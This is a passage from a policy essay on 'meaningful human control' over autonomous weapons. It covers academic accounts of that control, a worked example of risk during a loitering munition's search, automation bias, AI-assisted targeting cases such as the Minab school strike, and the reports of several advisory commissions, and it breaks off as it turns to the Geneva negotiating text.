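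Weeks later Heyns told the Human Rights Council that people should retain "meaningful control over weapons of war", as quoted in International Business Times' *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. Campaigners also began to use the phrase to define what they wanted to ban. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) described fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without such control. A phrase that defines a ban has to be more exact than one that describes good practice, and this has caused problems ever since.

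### Four conditions

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for CCW delegates, began with two cases that they expected most people to reject. In one, a machine applies force without any human control. In the other, a person presses "fire" whenever a computer says so, without understanding why. They proposed four conditions for something better:

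- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that its user can find out why it did something.
- The user has accurate information about the result they want, how the weapon works, and the place where it will operate.
- A person acts while that information is still current, and someone or something can intervene in time.
- People answer for what they start, and so do the organisations that built and supplied the system.

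These conditions apply to each attack, at the lowest level of command where someone has to make a legal judgement. A general who orders drones to destroy the enemy's armour in a province does not control the individual attacks in this sense. Roff and Moyes add that a commander can predict less as the search covers a larger area and lasts longer.

Roff and Moyes's condition on timing allows intervention by "another system, process, or human", because some weapons act too fast for people to stop. An automatic cut-off could therefore meet that part of the condition. This is sensible for a gun that shoots down missiles, but an army could use the same allowance to replace a human supervisor with software.

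The word "attack" causes a larger problem because humanitarian law does not define how long an attack lasts or how far it extends. If an army can call a week-long search of a province a single attack, one human decision at launch is enough to meet a requirement for human control over each attack.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that policy-makers and engineers still lacked a theory of what "meaningful human control" meant. They adapted one from the debate on free will, in which John Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an act if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the way its users decide, and from this they derive two conditions for meaningful human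 control.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts those reasons depend on. If children walked into the target area and this gave the commander a reason to stop, the weapon would stop. Good results are not enough, because a system can produce them by responding to the wrong facts. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

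*Tracing* means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A weapon can meet either condition without the other. For example, a drone might have learned to recognise tanks by the snow around them. Its commander knows this, and knows she will be blamed if it hits a snowbound bus, but launches it anyway, hoping there are none. The attack traces to her, but the drone does not track her reasons, because it responds to snow rather than to the tanks she wants to hit.

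In a hypothetical case, a drone reliably breaks off its attack whenever civilians come near. Its programmers know its limits but assume the army will take responsibility for using it. The commander accepts that responsibility but has had no training and badly overestimates what the drone can do. The drone tracks the right reasons on this mission, but no one both understands it and expects to answer for it.

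On this account, a person may lack control over a strike they approved seconds beforehand but have control over a weapon they launched much earlier. Control also doesn't make an attack right, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to commit a war crime meets both conditions.

Testers can check much of the tracking condition, and courts already ask questions like those behind the tracing condition. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't settle whose reasons count or how reliably a weapon must respond to them, which they leave to law and moral argument. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) was still trying to resolve an ambiguity in the discussion and make the account easier for designers to use.

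### Half an hour over a road

An officer watches live video of a fixed area crossed by a road. He sees no civilian vehicles and releases a loitering munition to find a rocket launcher hidden there. On average, two civilian vehicles enter the area each hour. How long does his assessment stay valid?

If vehicles arrive independently at a steady rate of *r* an hour, the chance that at least one has arrived *t* hours after his last look is

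1 − *e*⁻ʳᵗ

With *r* = 2, the results are:

| Time since the last human look | Chance that a civilian vehicle has arrived |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3% |
| 3 minutes | 10% |
| 10 minutes | 28% |
| 30 minutes | 63% |

After half an hour, the officer's belief that the road is empty is probably false. The weapon has not malfunctioned, but his information is out of date, and so is his judgement of how many civilians the strike might harm.

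Area affects the risk in the same way as time. If traffic is spread evenly, half the area has half the arrivals, so the officer can wait twice as long for the same risk. Another look also lowers the risk, because the wait is then counted from that look. A munition that searches for 30 minutes while sending back video can strike within three minutes of the last look, as long as its operator watches and can call it off. What the weapon does when it loses its link is as important as how long its battery lasts, because if jamming cuts the link and the munition carries on alone, the risk climbs back towards 63 percent.

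Frequent looks help less against mistaken identity. If the munition uses the recogniser described earlier, which wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian vehicles, it will flag about two of the roughly 100 that enter the search area in 50 hours. Splitting those hours into shorter flights doesn't change that number. To catch these errors, a person has to see each flagged vehicle before the munition dives.

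The formula's results are also too favorable because it assumes steady traffic. In a real war, the first explosion may send a whole village onto the road at once.

### Four wordings for the same search

Governments have proposed several alternatives to meaningful human control, and they would treat the officer's search differently. Roff's *Meaningful Human Control or Appropriate Human Judgment?*, a December 2016 paper for the CCW's review conference, compares two of them. It appears in Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control*.

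| Wording | What it asks of people | A 30-minute search without another look | Frame it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | Understanding, time and authority over each attack | Hard to justify on this road | Human rights and humanitarian law |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (US directive) | A judgement somewhere between design and launch, at a level officials consider appropriate | Allowed if the reviewers and the commander accept the risk | Security, and technology in its procedures |
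| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" (the Geneva rolling text) | Judgement and some power to limit the weapon, depending on the circumstances | Doubtful here, easier to justify over open sea | Technology, with room for the other two |
| "Human responsibility" | Someone who answers for the result | Allowed, and so is a search of three hours | Security |

The main difference is between judgement and control. A commander can judge at 14:00 that an attack is lawful and then have no influence on what happens at 14:30. Control implies that he can still influence it, either directly or through limits he set in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, who made a similar point when she called "judgment" the more passive word.

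"Human responsibility" is the weakest requirement before an attack, because an army can name a responsible officer without giving him any way to prevent a mistake. Human rights lawyers also want someone to be responsible, but they don't think blaming someone after an attack can replace control before it. The word "appropriate" leaves open who decides what is appropriate. Under the American directive, Pentagon officials decide, while a treaty might at least let other states ask for reasons.

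The frames also lead to different limits on the search. Governments seldom define their phrases with numbers, so these limits are inferred from the logic of each frame and from the example.

| Frame | Time | Area | Type of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | As long as the mission needs, at the commander's discretion | Wide enough to find the launcher, but away from forces whose loss could widen the war | Any lawful target, perhaps excluding a nuclear rival's warning radars |
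| Technology | Until the measured risk reaches an agreed ceiling | Only terrain and traffic like those in the tests | Only types the software recognises reliably |
| Human rights and humanitarian law | As short as possible, under supervision | Somewhere without civilians, which rules out this road | Military objects such as the launcher, never people |

An engineer who accepted a 5 percent chance of an unseen civilian vehicle would require a person to look at the area no more than 92 seconds before the strike. At 1 percent, the limit would be 18 seconds. The formula does not determine which risk is acceptable, and a humanitarian lawyer might reject both because the officer could wait for a better place to strike. On an empty stretch of sea, the engineer and the lawyer would probably both accept a search of several hours for a warship.

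### When the person in control can't control much

Crews who operate air defences have faced this problem for decades. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and examines four kinds of system involved in disasters. Three of them shot down airliners: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and a Ukrainian airliner over Iran in 2020. The fourth, the American Patriot missile system, has shot down friendly aircraft.

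"Meaning-less Human Control" concludes that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, which leaves them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". The software handles the routine work, and people have to notice when it is wrong, often in seconds. In March 2003 a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they shot down the jet, killing both airmen.

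Bode and Watts argue that operators have real control only if they understand how the system chooses targets, what its weaknesses are, and what is happening around them. They must also be able to question the machine's choice and abort the attack. Better training helps, but in their view it can't give a crew more time to respond to an incoming missile.

Their evidence shows how control can fail, but it can't show how often, because they chose the four cases for their failures and did not count the engagements in which crews caught an error. The cases also differ. In 1988 the computers of the USS *Vincennes* correctly recorded the Iranian airliner as climbing, while stressed crew members reported that it was descending towards them. They would have done better to trust the machine. (Bode and Watts support a new treaty, and the campaign group Drone Wars UK collaborated on their study.)

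Experiments are better at isolating automation bias. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues gave 80 students a simulated flying task, some with a computer that prompted them and some without. When the computer failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those who used the instruments alone. Students also followed wrong advice from the computer when accurate instruments contradicted it. The participants weren't soldiers, so the percentages don't carry over to a targeting cell, but the same bias probably occurs there.

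More recently Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most experienced. A short training course could therefore increase operators' trust in AI without improving their judgment, although a survey can't reproduce the pressure of combat.

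### Recommended targets in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Armies that use software to recommend targets can truthfully say that a person approves every strike, but journalists have reported cases in which that person seems to have used very little judgement.

Israel has used systems called Lavender and Habsora to find targets faster in Gaza, as Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* mentions. The most detailed account of Lavender came from *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner Local Call in April 2024, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that an internal check of several hundred names found about 10 percent were wrong. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

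That check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The account rests on six anonymous people, though they had worked with the system and their versions largely agreed. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the army's records.

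The public evidence from Ukraine is thinner. Its defence ministry says its Avengers software spots about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in drone video, but it has published little about how carefully people check these detections. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer thinks an American strike in Iran exposed a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare. One developer's opinion is not enough to establish how common the problem is.

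Many Ukrainian drones use a more limited form of autonomy, in which the pilot picks a target on the screen and the software flies the last stretch through the jamming. A drone that covers the final kilometre at 100 kilometres an hour flies itself for 36 seconds. On the officer's road, the chance of a new civilian vehicle appearing in that time would be 2 percent.

The strike in Iran hit a girls' school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, called the assault nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003 (Bloomberg Government, *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*,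 2026).

Cooper also insisted in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. In April he added that humans were "always in the loop", The Morung Express reported in *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

He may well be right about Minab, but the decision relied on an outdated listing of the school as a military site. Satellite pictures analysed by the Washington Post show that the school had gained separate entrances by early 2016 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). One analyst had reportedly questioned the listing as early as 2019, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) to the defence secretary. Three sources told CNN that commanders had bypassed warnings that the target database was out of date, according to Common Dreams.

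Accounts of the software's role differ. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably human. Sources interviewed for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because software can recommend a target based on a mistake that people put in the record years earlier. A reviewer who sees only that record has little reason to object.

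This kind of error does not require AI either. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after its planners relied on outdated databases. But AI may have changed the pace of targeting. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes officials who told Bloomberg that staff reassessed more than a thousand targets in days, a job that took weeks or months in earlier wars.

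The time available to review each target depends on the number of reviewers. Twenty people working four 12-hour days would have had almost an hour for each of 1,000 targets, while two people would have had less than six minutes.

The strike failed Roff and Moyes' condition of accurate information, whatever the software did. Accountability is also in doubt, because the Pentagon had not released its inquiry's findings by late November. EconoTimes reports that a UN mission has cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

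The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This remedy comes from the technology frame and might work, because software that compares old and new satellite pictures could have noticed the entrances. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was whether anyone checks the results afterwards, rather than whether a person or a machine decides. He added that armies don't get tools that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

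### Is the phrase too vague to be law?

Opponents of the phrase "meaningful human control" say that nobody could tell when an army had violated such a requirement. UNIDIR noted early on that speakers used the phrase to mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks. An officer on trial for a weapon's half-hour search along a road could argue that he controlled the weapon by choosing the road, and the phrase alone would not be enough to prove him wrong.

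In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Moyes (2016) presented the phrase as a way to structure the debate. He and Roff wrote that its details had been left open "so as to foster conversation and agreement". They argued that critics who fixed on the word "meaningful" had missed its purpose, which was to show that states still had to work out the standard.

Leaving the term open helped build support. By 2015, Denmark was saying that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control, and the ICRC saw broad agreement among states on keeping some human control over critical functions. A proposal to require a human check every three minutes would have divided these governments. But leaving the term open didn't persuade the states that mattered most. Russia and Israel rejected the concept, and the United States kept its own wording. The Geneva drafts omit the word "meaningful".

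Vague terms can also work as law once practice has given them content, as it has for "proportionality". But Bode and Watts found that armies were already setting a standard for human control through the way they use air defences, and that this unspoken standard allows people a smaller role. A treaty that only repeated the phrase "meaningful human control" might approve whatever armies had come to regard as normal.

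The objection is therefore strong if "meaningful human control" is treated as a complete rule or as the boundary of a ban, but much weaker if it is treated as a general duty with specific duties attached. States could require a commander to set, before launch, the longest permitted time between human checks, to make the weapon break off if it loses its link, and to log both. For recommended targets, the log could also record the age of the intelligence and how long the reviewer spent on it. The public still doesn't know either figure for the school in Minab.

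## How commissions frame the problem and what they recommend

Governments and international organisations have appointed several bodies to advise them on military AI. Nearly all the advisers wanted people to keep some control over the use of force, but they disagreed about how much and whether securing it requires new law.

### A commission to keep America ahead

The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. *The Final Report*, published in March 2021, gives the commission's mandate as recommending ways to advance AI to meet the country's "national security and defense needs". In the *Letter from the Executive Director*, the head of NSCAI's staff called this a mission to maintain America's advantage in AI, and thanked the government departments that had lent civilian and military personnel.

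Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. Other members came from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, Google's cloud business, universities and government research. At first, the commission met largely in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued, and a federal court ruled in 2020 that the commission had to open its meetings.

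NSCAI's commissioners worried that China might overtake the United States and that rivals might field badly tested weapons that start a war by accident. Their chapter on weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, concludes that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law if a human authorises their use, and that the Pentagon's existing procedures are good enough to ensure this. The commission borrowed staff from the military, so it was not a fully independent inspector of the Pentagon, though that doesn't make its judgement wrong.

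The commissioners endorsed the Pentagon's policy of "appropriate levels of human judgment". They added that once a person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon can complete the remaining steps by itself. How often a person has to authorise it again depends on the setting. A weapon that spends a long time over a city may need approval more often than one under the sea. Where planners consider it feasible and necessary, the weapon should stop at set points until someone has reviewed its status and approved the next step.

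For a munition searching a busy road, this could come close to the repeated human checks that campaigners want, except that the commander's own side decides whether the checks are necessary. The commissioners rejected a rule that a human must approve every step, because commanders might then switch to unguided weapons that kill more civilians.

They gave three reasons for opposing a global ban:

- States had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is.
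- Nobody could verify compliance without short-notice access to the code in a rival's weapons.
- Russia and China would probably make empty promises, so a ban would mainly constrain the United States and its allies. If only the allies joined, their forces might find it harder to fight alongside American ones.

The first reason has been much weaker since states agreed on a defining text in September 2026. The second is strongest against rules about who made a decision.

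The evidence for the third reason was mixed. The commissioners cited Russian ground robots that had performed badly in Syria and, for China, a manufacturer's advertisement for the Blowfish A3, a drone supposedly capable of autonomous strikes. They also found "little evidence" that rivals had careful procedures like the Pentagon's, but noted that any such procedures in Russia and China were secret. That is a reason to be cautious about both countries, but it doesn't show that either would break a treaty.

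The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) urged the United States to declare that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. Nobody could verify such a promise, but the commissioners argued that it could still help, because a government that trusts its rivals not to automate their launch decisions has less reason to automate its own.

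They allowed software a larger role in nuclear warning. In a footnote, they wrote that AI should help to detect launches and filter out false alarms.

The Biden administration took up the nuclear recommendation. Its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review repeated the broad promise of human control that the United States had made with Britain and France earlier that year. That promise went further than the commission had asked. China agreed to a narrower commitment in 2024. The commission did not change policy on a ban, because the government already opposed one.

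Reactions to the report depended largely on whether readers accepted the race with China. Defense One's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) welcomed it as the start of a national technology strategy. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* criticized it for reinforcing a bipartisan belief that America was in a long struggle with China for supremacy. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, drew attention to the report's other main message, the risk of accidental war.

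### The House of Lords asks for caution

In January 2023 the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament, set up a committee on AI in weapon systems at the suggestion of Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat. According to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023), the committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, including one from Drone Wars UK.

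Lord Lisvane, a former chief clerk of the House of Commons, chaired the committee. Its members included a former defence secretary, Lord Browne, and a former head of the armed forces, Lord Houghton. Drone Wars UK objected that the members all came from the political and military establishment. The objection is mostly fair, although the Bishop of Coventry was also a member.

The members began with the Ministry of Defence's promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible", rather than with a foreign rival, and asked whether the ministry had kept it. In their report of 1 December 2023, *Proceed with Caution*, they concluded that the promise had "not lived up to reality" and that the ministry was less open than it claimed. According to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, they wanted ministers to seek "democratic endorsement" for autonomous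 weapons and give Parliament a larger role in decisions about them. This makes the problem partly one of consent, which the security, technology and human rights frames tend to leave out.

The committee's other recommendations were more familiar. It asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and to improve how it buys AI. It wrote that human control should be "consistently embedded at all stages of a system's lifecycle, from design to deployment". It also called for faster progress towards an effective international instrument but did not choose between a binding treaty and a voluntary text. Leaving that open probably made it easier for members from several parties to agree.

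They were bolder on nuclear weapons. They wanted Britain to lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications, Airforce Technology reported. Nuclear communications include the links that carry warnings and orders, so such a ban would go well beyond keeping a human in charge of the launch decision.

The government replied on 21 February 2024. In the Lords debate that April, the defence minister Lord Minto said the government agreed with the advice to proceed with caution, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). Ministers could agree easily because they maintained that they were already being cautious. They declined to adopt a definition and saw no need for a new treaty. They promised human political control of nuclear weapons but did not accept a ban on AI in the systems around them.

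Britain says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, but Parliament can't easily check that promise because the government refuses to define them. Critics said in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* that the government's reply merely confirmed a course ministers had already chosen.

### The Global Commission's long list

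The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) at the first REAIM summit in 2023. Its mandate was to improve understanding among the groups that work on the subject and to advise governments, armed forces and companies. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, served as its secretariat, and Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it.

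The 17 other commissioners were mostly academics, and they disagreed about autonomous weapons before they met. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh had campaigned for a ban, and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell had argued for one in print. Michael Horowitz had overseen the revision of the Pentagon's directive. Jeroen van den Hoven had helped develop the "tracking and tracing" account of human control, and Yi Zeng is a prominent Chinese AI researcher. A separate group of 31 experts advised the commission.

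GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (September 2025) thanks the defence ministries of Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and Spain for comments on drafts. The Red Cross and researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also commented. No American, Chinese or Russian ministry is on the list. According to HCSS's *GC REAIM Publications*, Britain's foreign ministry paid for the experts' policy papers, but the experts chose their own subjects. The commissioners say the final judgements are their own.

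They defined the problem as a gap in governance. International efforts had concentrated on civilian AI or on autonomous weapons, they argued, and had neglected everything in between. To decide which military uses deserve most attention, they asked four questions about each:

1. How different is it from civilian uses?
2. Could a failure kill people or wreck a mission?
3. How far does it depend on machine learning, which is harder to predict than fixed rules?
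4. Could an error spread to other systems?

Four uses ranked highest: command and communications, intelligence and surveillance, weapons and vehicles, and cyber and information operations. Military medicine ranked lower because it resembles civilian medicine, even though a failure can kill a patient. The lower ranking makes sense if civilian regulators already supervise the same software, but a field hospital may use that software where regulators have no access.

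The ranking places software that recommends targets at the same level of seriousness as the weapon that hits them. The commissioners also wrote that there was little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces harm to civilians. The American commission had been more hopeful, arguing that better recognition could reduce mistaken attacks, but this was a possibility rather than a measured result.

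The Global Commission overstates some of its evidence. It says it is "established" that autonomous weapons have a "war bias", meaning a tendency to escalate. However, the study it cites tested language models making military and diplomatic decisions in simulations. The result is worrying for commanders who ask language models for advice, but it does not establish how a drone that recognises tanks will behave.

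### What "responsibility by design" would require

The commissioners' central idea is that armies and companies should build legal and ethical duties into a system from the start, instead of leaving its user to cope with the flaws. They apply this to every stage from the first plans to disposal. For the vehicle recogniser described earlier, the main steps would be:

- Before development, lawyers and engineers identify the laws that apply and turn them into design requirements.
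- Officials record who is responsible for each decision, including who may approve a new area of use.
- The system logs its data, settings, software updates and outputs, and the points at which a person intervened.
- Operators learn to recognise automation bias, and they help to shape the design before the army buys it.
- Testers repeat their checks after important updates, and officials repeat the risk assessment as the system's use changes.

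If a commander moved the recogniser from a front line to a town, the records would show who had allowed it and what tests that person had seen. This would help investigators and might make officials more careful. But the commissioners set no maximum error rate, and they don't require an army to show the records to outsiders.

For human control, they use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement", which is close to the wording of the Geneva drafts. To put this into practice, they suggest building in "defeaters", signals that give an operator a reason to doubt the machine. For instance, a targeting screen could show that a building's military listing is ten years old. Another approach is software that flags difficult moral choices and leaves them to a person. This works only if the software can tell which choices are difficult, and it will raise no flag if it classifies a difficult choice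 as easy with high confidence.

### Signs of compromise

*Responsible by Design* contains no dissenting statement, but the *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, which GC REAIM wrote for the UN secretary-general in 2025, shows some of the views the commission's members held before they finished the report.

At the time, a number of commissioners and experts regarded bringing AI into nuclear command, control and communications as a red line, which is roughly the House of Lords position. The final recommendation covers only the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, which should remain under human control. Like the American-Chinese statement of 2024, it does not cover warning software.

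The final wording is also unclear about whether commitments must be legally binding. The commissioners wrote that states should agree on human control "at a legally binding level", but that they may do so through an international agreement or national policy declarations, which are usually not binding. The call for binding commitments and the option of policy declarations would suit different members of the commission, though it has not explained how it arrived at them.

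A supporting footnote lists all five long-established nuclear powers as having committed themselves. It cites a joint paper by Britain, France and the United States and a news report on the American agreement with China, neither of which includes a commitment by Russia.

The submission mentioned an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems only as an idea under discussion, but in the final report the commissioners called on states to negotiate a legally binding one, modelled on the American-Soviet naval agreement of 1972. They argue that the 1972 agreement worked because it dealt with one specific route to a war that neither side wanted. An equivalent for AI would include some peacetime openness about each side's systems. As a security measure, such an agreement appeals to governments that would not accept a rule based on human dignity.

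The commissioners also recommended a permanent international dialogue, which could grow out of annual REAIM meetings, and a network of experts to share knowledge and keep a record of incidents. They wrote that support for the two-tier approach to autonomous weapons was growing, but none of their five core recommendations is a ban on such weapons. They mentioned a framework treaty on military AI only as something states might consider.

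Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, understood the report differently. UNODA's *Responsible by Design* (2025) says that at an event in October 2025 she credited it with red lines, including a ban on AI selecting and engaging targets autonomously. She may have been thinking of a UN advisory body's call for such a ban, which the report quotes. Horowitz told the same audience that all states should be able to support the practical recommendations, which is a more accurate description of the report.

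Governments have so far taken up the commission's milder recommendations. The Netherlands presented a follow-up resolution on military AI to the General Assembly that autumn, and the Assembly adopted it by a large majority. The commissioners had hoped for a "Plan for Action" at the next REAIM summit. That summit took place in February 2026, and its text left out nuclear weapons, the subject of the commission's strongest recommendation.

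### Two bodies with a human rights mandate

In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council asked its Advisory Committee to study what new military technologies mean for human rights. Governments nominate the committee's 18 members and the Council elects them, but they serve as independent experts. The committee reported in 2025. Members of the Global Commission contributed to the study, so the two inquiries were not entirely separate.

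The Council's question largely settled the frame in advance, and the Council decides what to do with the committee's advice.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights had already addressed human control in 2015. The African Union elects its 11 members, who monitor how states apply the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. In a commentary on the right to life, they wrote that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force should be subject to "meaningful human control". They added that armies should consider new weapons technology only if it strengthens the protection of life for the people it affects. Like the UN Human Rights Committee's 2018 comment, this condition puts the burden of proof on the government.

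The commissioners went further in Resolution 473 of February 2021, which covers civilian as well as military AI. They asked African states to keep AI and robotics under meaningful human control and called for this emerging norm to become a recognised human rights principle. They also wanted governments to adapt imported AI to African conditions and consider African values when writing rules. Adapting imported AI is a practical concern for the military, because many African armies will buy software that foreign companies trained on faces, vehicles and roads from elsewhere.

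The resolution committed the commission to a wider study that could lead to guidelines. The commission's resolutions do not bind states, so their effect depends on whether courts, governments and treaty negotiators use them.

| Body | Mandate | Main risk named | Wording on human control | Strongest measure proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Advance AI to meet American security and defence needs | Losing the lead to China; accidental war | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | A public pledge that only humans authorise nuclear use, with similar pledges from Russia and China |
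| House of Lords committee, 2023 | Examine AI in weapon systems | A gap between the government's promises and its practice | Human control at every stage of a system's life | A prohibition on AI in nuclear command, control and communications |
| Global Commission, 2025 | Build shared understanding and advise states, armies and industry | Loss of human responsibility; escalation | "Context-appropriate human judgement" | Binding agreements on nuclear authorisation and on AI incidents |
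| African Commission, 2015 and 2021 | Promote and protect rights under the African Charter | Threats to life and other rights | "Meaningful human control" | Recognition of such control as a human rights principle |

### Do mandate and membership predict the advice?

A commission's mandate predicts fairly well which risk its report will emphasize. When Congress asked about American security, the report it received focused on the country's rivals, and human rights bodies focused on rights. This is partly to be expected, since advisers are supposed to answer the question they were asked.

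It is harder to predict which commission will recommend the strongest measure. The Lords committee took the strictest position on nuclear weapons, although its members included a former defence secretary and a former military chief, which might have suggested the mildest. For example, the American commissioners wanted AI to help warn of incoming missiles, the Global Commission's final recommendation would allow this, and the Lords would have prohibited it. Some of the Lords may have been more worried about a false warning because they had experience of command.

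The Global Commission is a second awkward case because its core recommendations do not include a ban on autonomous weapons, although several members wanted one and two well-known advocates of a ban, Russell and O'Connell, helped to lead its working groups. Its mandate probably mattered more than its membership. The commission has to bring communities together and sends drafts to six defence ministries, so it has good reason to look for proposals that nobody will reject.

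The African Commission did not call for a complete ban either, even though it had no generals or technology executives among its members. A requirement of meaningful human control would rule out some weapons but leave others lawful.

Four cases are too few to separate the influence of a commission's mandate from that of its membership, because the same people usually decide both. A government that wants advice on winning an AI race will write a mandate about the race and appoint people who believe there is one. The House of Lords committee fits this pattern least, perhaps because it was set up by Parliament rather than by the ministry it was examining.

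### Industry members and the case for adoption

The American commission has drawn the most suspicion. Information Age's *US urged to ignore AI weapons ban* pointed out that Schmidt, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Safra Catz of Oracle were among those advising against a treaty. Amazon, Oracle and Schmidt's former company, Google, sell computing services that armies need for AI. The commission also asked for $40 billion in federal investment in AI, which its members called "a modest down payment", according to ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle each had an employee on the commission, and in December 2022 the Pentagon chose all four companies to compete for cloud computing orders worth up to $9 billion.

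Schmidt told reporters that the recommendations reflected the commission's consensus and the views of hundreds of experts in technology, policy and ethics, as quoted in VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Defenders can add that Congress needed people who had built large AI systems, that most such people work for a few companies, and that those four employees were a minority of the 15 commissioners.

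A panel's consensus doesn't rule out the influence of a conflict of interest, because its members can agree for the wrong reasons. But that influence would explain little about the commission's position on a ban. The government opposed one before the commission met, and neither the Lords nor the mostly academic Global Commission made one a central demand. The conflict matters more for the spending recommendations, because the companies stood to gain directly from them and the British and international reports contain no similar request to compare them with.

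## How states negotiated the Geneva text, 2024 to 2026

The delegations in Geneva had to settle each clause by consensus, whereas a commission can publish whatever its members will sign. In November 2023 the CCW's parties asked the expert group to agree on "elements of an instrument" in time for the review conference at the end of 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. A Dutch ambassador called this a "carefully crafted formula" in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. States that wanted a treaty could treat the elements as a first draft, while those that opposed one had agreed only to a list of elements.

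Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, turned the list into a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments. The group met formally for 30 days over three years, he said at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 (automatic transcript, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate a treaty based on the draft (Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026)). A year later 76 states were ready, 70 of them parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members (Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026)).

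The group adopted its report in early September 2026. Four parts of the text changed as follows.

| | 18 December 2025 | June and July 2026 | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
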